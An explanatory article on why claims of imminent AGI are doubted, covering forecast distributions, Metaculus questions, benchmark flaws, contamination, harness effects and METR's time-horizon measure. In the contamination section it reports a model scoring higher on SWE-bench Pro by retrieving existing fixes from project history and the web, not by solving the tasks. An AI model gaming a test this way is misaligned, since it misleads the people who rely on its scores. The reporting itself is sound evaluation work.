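# Why analysts distrust claims that AGI is imminent, and what counts as rigorous evidence for AI timelines

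## What does a claim that AGI is near assert, and on what grounds is it doubted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. In a spring 2026 interview reported by R&D World, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that current systems are superhuman at many tasks but still struggle with some very basic ones. He nonetheless put the field "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved in five years from mid-century towards the near term, and that some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

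"Imminent" here means within about five years, or by the end of 2031 counting from late 2026. A claim that AGI is imminent involves a date, a level of capability and a degree of confidence, but speakers often leave the last two unstated. Two people can therefore name the same year but mean quite different machines, or argue over the year when they agree about the technology.

### A timeline is a distribution

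Forecasters call a forecast of AGI's arrival a timeline. In its useful form it is a probability distribution, with some probability on each year and a remainder for the case where AGI comes very late or never. Suppose that a forecaster (an invented one) writes down the following at the end of 2026:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
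| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 8% | 18% |
| 2030 | 9% | 27% |
| 2031 | 7% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033 | 4% | 43% |
| 2034 | 3% | 46% |
| 2035 | 2% | 48% |
| 2036 | 2% | 50% |
| 2037–2050 | 20% | 70% |
| 2051–2100 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2100 or never | 15% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2030. The median, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI even odds, is 2036. The 10th percentile, the year by which the chance reaches one in ten, is 2028. The forecast has no average year because it gives some probability to AGI never arriving. The most likely year falls inside the five-year window, but the forecaster gives only a 34% chance of AGI within that window, and so thinks AGI is probably not imminent. The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed by the possibility that AGI arrives very late, while it cannot arrive before now.

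Which summary of a forecast matters depends on how it will be used. A person betting at even odds wants the median, while a government may care more about the 10th percentile. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planners preparing for a conflict over Taiwan even when they consider it unlikely.

*AI 2027* shows how readers can mistake one summary for another. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published this scenario in April 2025. It narrates, almost month by month, how an AI company automates its own research and ends up with systems far beyond human ability, with the decisive steps in 2027. Many readers took the year in the title for the centre of the authors' forecast. The authors later explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. So if 2027 ends without AGI, their forecast loses something, but only in proportion to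 the probability they had placed on that year. (The timelines model that they published alongside the scenario is a separate piece of evidence.)

Such percentages deserve trust to the extent that the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts. AGI will arrive at most once, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

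### How the target moves the date

Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' predictions, runs two questions on AGI that differ in what a system must do to qualify. Each question has between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

The criteria for the easier target appeared in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. At that time the platform called this target AGI outright; the label "weakly general AI" came later. A single unified system has to meet four conditions, all of which the platform considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

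- It passes a Turing test (a judge converses with it and tries to tell it from a human) of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
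- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Two of these rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems, or on something close to them. None of the four involves holding down a job. Laboratories also have little commercial reason to meet the limits on SAT papers and hours of play, so the question could plausibly stay open for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is.

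The harder question asks for the "first general AI system". Its criteria need only be completable "by at least some humans", according to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Turing test now lasts two hours, with adversarial judges, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also answer questions well across many fields of expertise and meet a robotics requirement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, found this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags, so an AI that could do any remote job might still fail. Yet the criteria don't cover working independently over long periods or producing new scientific insight, so a system might pass but be of little use in most remote jobs.

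The medians have moved a good deal. At the end of August 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. The table shows the Metaculus medians for both questions at that date, in October 2025, in June 2026, and at the latest reading. The brackets give the range that holds the middle half of the probability.

| Date of reading | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
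|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

On the easier question, the median Metaculus forecast moved fourteen months later in less than ten months, then more than nine months earlier between June and October 2026. The median on the harder question barely changed until June, then moved two years and three months earlier by October. That shift made AGI in the harder sense imminent by the five-year yardstick, which it had not been in June. Large moves need not be a fault, since forecasters ought to respond to news, but they do mean that a Metaculus forecast is worth little without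 the date on which it was read.

The recent jump looks less dramatic over a longer period. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of October 2031 for the harder question, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. After more than three years of further progress, that median is only about a year sooner. The easier target is still unmet, although most or all of 2026, the year in the headline, has passed.

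In the last row, a quarter of the probability for "weakly general AI" lies before 23 September 2026, a month before the reading was taken. The rules allow this because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges only recognise it later. Some forecasters may think such a system already exists, and others may not have updated their entries.

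Even so, on the same site and the same day, the two sets of criteria yield medians more than three years apart. Surveys of researchers show a far larger gap. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher gave even odds to "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and to "full automation of labor" only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two milestones sound similar. The RAND review defines high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. (Language models drafted most of its text, according to its preface, and the researchers checked and revised it.) The gap is very hard to justify under the first definition, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, but some of it makes sense under the second.

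Other definitions of AGI set the bar elsewhere. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outdo people at "most economically valuable work". One group of researchers scores AI against ten domains of human cognition, and on its scale GPT-4 reached 27% of AGI and GPT-5 reached 57%. Forecasters of "transformative AI" set the bar at a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution, regardless of test performance. At the low end, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but he meant an AI agent that produces a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

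People also mean different stages by the "arrival" of AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on the economy. Past technologies are an uncertain guide to how long the gaps between these stages will be. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

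### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some timelines cover a narrower question than they appear to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition, under which a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

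The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047.

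So 2050 is a conditional median, and a reader who wants the overall chance of AGI by a given year has to multiply the conditional chance by 80%. That gives 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so the chance by 2031 is below 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 by linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. This arithmetic is rough, because the product of two median answers need not equal the median of each expert's own product. But a newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" has probably placed their even-odds date several years too early.

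The Metaculus medians carry no such condition. In August 2025 its users put a 2.3% probability on "weakly general AI" arriving after 2200, and the median includes that share. In June 2026 the median for the harder Metaculus question was February 2033, which is comparable in this respect with the institute's 2057. But the two forecasts use different definitions and come from different people. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. The institute's panel was also forecasting when its own members would agree, which could lag behind the technology. These figures don't show how much of the 24-year gap each difference explains. Definitions are unlikely to explain all of it, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

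### Where the dates come from

Forecasts of AGI come in five main kinds:

- Surveys ask a group of people, usually AI researchers, for a probability or a year.
- Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the predictions of many users and update continuously. They need questions that a judge can settle, which Sarma and colleagues think pushes them towards narrower and easier targets, and so towards earlier dates.
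- Trend extrapolation carries a measured series forward, for example the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, until it reaches a level that the forecaster equates with AGI.
- Simulation models describe the causes of progress in equations, such as spending on computing power or the help that AI gives to AI research. The modeller fills in estimates and obtains a distribution of dates.
- Scenarios narrate one possible course of events in detail. Their authors may attach a probability to it or none at all.

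The different kinds of forecast draw on one another. A scenario may take its dates from a simulation, whose inputs include an extrapolated trend, and survey respondents may have read all three. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

### Two kinds of sceptic

Some sceptics think the date is wrong. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams accepts that AI is heading towards automated AI research and very capable systems, but doubts the speed and scale that proponents predict. He argues partly that a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in human history should start with a low prior, the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence. He grants that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, goes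 further and holds that large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, are flawed imitators and the wrong basis for betting that AGI is close.

Other sceptics think that the evidence supports no date, early or late. Sarma and colleagues come close to this view. They decline to offer a definitive timeline because "such precision would be misleading", and they recommend that governments prepare for a range of futures. But they think some inputs, such as trends in computing power, do have predictive value, and they take it seriously that several methods have shifted towards earlier dates.

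Saying that nobody knows when AGI will arrive is a claim about the evidence. It doesn't imply that AGI is decades away, since ignorance about the date leaves early years open as well as late ones. Sceptics sometimes move from "the case for 2030 is weak" to "there will be no AGI by 2030", but the second statement is a forecast that events can refute, and it needs its own argument.

Both kinds of sceptic make much the same complaints. Benchmark scores may be poor measures of the ability to do real work, and the leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between systems within about two years. Extrapolating a trend can give very different dates depending on the curve forecasters fit and the threshold they set for AGI. The simulation models have had little independent testing, and many of their inputs are guesses. AI forecasters have a patchy record, and some of the most confident run companies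 that need investors. Lastly, a published date may depend more on its author's prior beliefs than on the data in the paper, which can happen as easily with a date of 2060 as with one of 2028.

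## Do AI benchmarks measure progress towards AGI?

Rising benchmark scores don't by themselves show that AGI is near. Many people who predict short timelines cite cases where the best score on a difficult benchmark climbed from almost nothing to almost 100% in a year or two. They argue that the underlying ability must have grown, and that if this happens on one benchmark after another, general ability can't be far off. But scores can rise for reasons unrelated to ability, and a test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Even a real gain in a broad ability doesn't show how much is still missing.

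### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source projects. The AI system gets a description of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a change, which must pass hidden tests. Before the release, OpenAI had three experts review each task to screen out bad ones.

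OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that was missing from the task description. One test imported a function by the name the original programmer had given it, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed. Other tests checked for whole features that the description left out.

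The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model tended to fail, the audit was much better suited to finding good solutions that the tests rejected than bad solutions that they accepted. The faults it found push scores down. If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading score at the time was 80.9%.

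OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the advice within five months. The leading score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. This time some faults also raised scores, because some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

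The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks in the benchmark were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers were right. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and good guesses or prior knowledge of the fix may explain others.

FrontierMath had an even higher rate of errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built this set of unpublished problems with professional mathematicians. The hardest group, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a specialist several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in much the same order afterwards but all scored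 higher. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, which lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's. The errors are therefore a good reason to distrust the old scores, but those scores understated progress.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. One way to detect it is to check whether the model can reproduce material it should never have seen. For each SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, then gave it 15 turns to try to elicit those details from three other models. OpenAI used another model to rate how much each reply revealed, and also checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given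 only the task's ID.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal contamination. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter, though the task description did not explicitly state this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

None of this evidence measures how many percentage points the inflation adds to scores. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, which suggests the size of the effect, but memory may also have helped on sound tasks, and luck may explain some of the 31. A better method is to retest models without access to the answers. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, did something like this with SWE-bench Pro, according to a summary on the blog Hyrax (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when it could search the project's history and the web, and in 63% of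 its successes it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access.

This is looking up answers during the test rather than contamination of the training data, but it inflates a score in a similar way. Counting every suspicious success overstates how much the score was inflated. The retrieved fixes made up about 55 of the model's 87 points, but it lost only 14 points without them, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks unaided. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, still thought the copying serious enough to drop the test.

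OpenAI has the solutions to some FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI withholds the rest. If this access had helped OpenAI's models much, they should do better on the problems OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported the reverse: GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 visible Tier 4 problems and 50% of the 20 withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gave figures of 25% and 55% for the later GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the visible problems, by 52% to 42%, but Epoch found neither of that model's gaps statistically significant. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could mask some benefit from access, but the results show no sign of a large one.

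Inflated benchmark scores exaggerate the rate of progress only if the inflation grows over time. A constant ten-point inflation would raise every score without changing the trend. On a public benchmark, the inflation probably does grow, as more solutions and discussion of them reach the web and then the training data. But the leading score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, and even if the whole 14-point effect had appeared during that time, 43 points of the gain would remain.

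### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, a program that passes it the questions, gives it tools, manages its record of earlier steps and limits how much it may write. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all providers' models alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% and says the model saturates the benchmark.

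Both scores can be right, but they suit different purposes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and that is the better one for comparing laboratories. Someone who wants to know what an AI system can do at its best has reason to prefer the higher score, since people also work better with good tools. But it would be misleading to chart earlier models on the standard harness alongside Astra on the custom one, because 37 points of Astra's score would come from the software rather than the model.

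Benchmarks often change in less conspicuous ways. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on FrontierMath because they kept running out, and it re-ran only some recent strong models (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In February 2026, it overhauled its harness for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it now labels "Flawed" (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

### Who pays for the test and who picks the score

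In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that readers had not known until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned OpenAI's support and that many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about it.

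Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had all the problem statements, and the solutions to all but 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It could have told all its contributors that an AI company was paying, but had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

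A laboratory can keep that promise and still gain from access to the problems. It can test many experimental versions of a model on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, so the benchmark shapes the design even if its problems never enter the training data. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch's result later differed from OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, but outsiders can't tell which of these explains the difference.

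Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. Some providers could retract scores they disliked, which helps even if the variants are all equally good, because every measured score contains some random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 27 equal variants will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Meta's public entry was also a version specially tuned for conversation, so the votes did not rate the model that Meta released for general use.

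### Construct validity

A score with none of these faults may still not measure what people take it to measure. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. A mental arithmetic exam, for example, could be free of errors and leaks and still be a poor test of mathematical talent.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the builders of benchmarks deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the earliest from 2018 and the latest from 2024. Keywords cut these to 2,189 and a language model to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and examined 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Among their findings:

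- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read, and the sample ends in 2024, before Tier 4 or ARC-AGI-3 existed. Still, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where a program compares the response with a stored answer. This matters for AGI because much skilled work has no such answer. Developers can also train models most easily on tasks that a program can grade, so scores may well rise fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks over-represent.

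A problem can also test a different skill from the one its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Finding it was useful research, but it is weak evidence of the mathematical reasoning that the problem was meant to require.

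Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them capability tests, to check whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. One social bias test produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests.

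A sceptic can conclude that a dozen rising benchmarks provide far fewer than a dozen separate pieces of evidence. A proponent of short timelines can answer that a single general ability lies behind all of them, as one would hope to see on the way to AGI. The rankings are consistent with both views. The models ranged from very small to very large, and if large models are better at almost everything, rankings will be similar across benchmarks even where the skills are distinct. Among the strongest models, relative performance varies a little by skill. Astra leads in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Correlations between existing tests also can't show how models would do on work that none of the tests covers.

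### Why percentages mislead about dates

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, while ability has no such limits. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that Desai and colleagues also use, makes the relation explicit. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If all the problems are equally hard, *p* is also the expected score, and rearranging gives

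ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. When ability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, but the percentage does not. For example, if a system starts at −4 and gains one unit every three months, its score rises from 2% to 5% in the first quarter, from 27% to 50% in the fourth, and from 95% to 98% in the eighth. An observer would see a stall, a breakthrough and then a plateau, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

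The table below shows FrontierMath Tier 4 scores on the two scales. GPT-5 Pro's 13% comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The last two rows use the corrected problems.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2% | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | +3.9 |

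The ten-point gain from Fable 5 to Astra is smaller than the twelve-point gain from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, but nearly three times as large in log-odds. It amounts to about four problems, so chance could account for a good part of it. The rows are also not fully comparable. Technical errors spoiled eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI reported Astra's score itself. Part of the jump to 88% comes from corrections to the problems.

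Faulty items make the distortion worse because they lower the highest achievable score without anybody noticing. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 0.35 in log-odds, which looked like a slowdown. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible and no model passed any of them, the leading models went from about 90% to 97% of the remaining tasks, a gain of 1.25, more than three times as large. That assumption is too simple, since GPT-5.2 did pass some near-impossible tasks, and contamination makes all these scores less reliable.

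Log-odds help to compare the pace of progress at different times, but they can't be used to predict a date for AGI because no value on the scale corresponds to it. A forecaster who extends the line for Tier 4 to 99% or 99.9% predicts only when models will solve nearly all the problems in Tier 4.

### What a saturated benchmark shows

Tests designed to last saturated quickly, meaning that scores became too high to tell systems apart. In July 2025 Grok 4 solved a single Tier 4 problem, and fourteen months later OpenAI reported a score of 98% on that tier. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed in 2025 to resist the methods of the time, saturated in about 18 months. Anyone who cited the low scores of 2025 as a sign of what language models could not do was wrong about those tasks.

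The faults described above don't support that view. The errors in FrontierMath lowered scores, and OpenAI's models did no better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see than on those it couldn't. Mathematicians are also finding uses for the systems. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

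When models saturate a sound benchmark, they can do tasks of that type nearly every time under the test's conditions. A sceptic who had named the benchmark in advance as a real obstacle should then become less sceptical. One who now says the test never measured anything important needs a reason that would have been just as good before models passed it. Such reasons often exist. For instance, each FrontierMath problem has one definite answer that a program can check, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose which questions are worth asking, as a research mathematician must.

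A saturated benchmark doesn't show how far a system's ability exceeds the hardest item, because a model just good enough for the test and a model far beyond it get the same score. It also doesn't show how the system would do on work unlike the test. When GPT-5.4 Pro set its record of 38% on Tier 4, it solved none of the problems in another Epoch set, which mathematicians had not yet solved. Epoch has since assembled 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had published a solution to any of these when the set appeared, so models had none to memorise, and solving even one would add to mathematics. But nobody knows how hard the problems are, so a low score would be difficult to interpret.

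Forecasters who want a trend they can extend have therefore looked for a measure without a maximum score. The best known is METR's time horizon, which rates an AI system by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks it can complete.

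## What does METR's time horizon show about the pace of AI?

METR's time horizon is good evidence that AI systems are improving fast at well-specified software tasks. It is much weaker evidence about the length of the jobs an AI system can take over from a person, although people often read it as a measure of this.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's chart, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about twelve hours. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group behind *AI 2027* has called the time horizon the best benchmark available for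 extrapolating to very capable AI.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An AI system usually finishes the same task several times faster, and a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work unsupervised for twelve hours.

### How METR obtains a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current version, 1.1, has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check. It also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

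Next, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these "baseliners" have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

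The AI system then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR plots the pass rates against the logarithm of the time humans take and fits an S-shaped logistic curve. Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives each a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% pass rate.

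### The formula, worked for Claude Opus 4.5

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the slope. A larger *b* makes success fall off faster as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon for any success rate:

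t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b).

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/b), which gives

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

With *h* and *b* known, the formula yields a success rate for every task length:

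| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This curve is very flat. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so the success rate doesn't drop sharply at the 50% point.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task may therefore produce another failure.

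The data can't support the first and last rows of the table. A METR (2026) post on the measure's limitations, by one of the original paper's main authors, explains why. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero. So the seven-second figure is not evidence that Opus 4.5 becomes unreliable on tasks that take a human longer than seven seconds. The last row is unsupported because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

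Even the 80% horizon needs careful interpretation, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If a model improves only on very hard tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model hasn't become worse at any task. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, and concluded that Opus 4.5 mainly excelled at longer tasks. That may be right, but the curve fitting could produce some of this pattern by itself.

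### How precise are the values?

When METR replaced the original suite in January 2026, it published both the old and new values. The brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
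| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% though the model was the same, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. In its announcement of version 1.1, METR (2026) says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. The original suite had 14 that take people eight hours or more. Version 1.1 has 31, but METR has measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, also counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original suite, so each makes up 7% of that group. The leading models of 2025 had their horizons in that range. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*,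 a co-author of METR's paper said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

That was defensible while models failed at most long tasks. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if its test suite includes many tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval around its estimate runs from about 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally either. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

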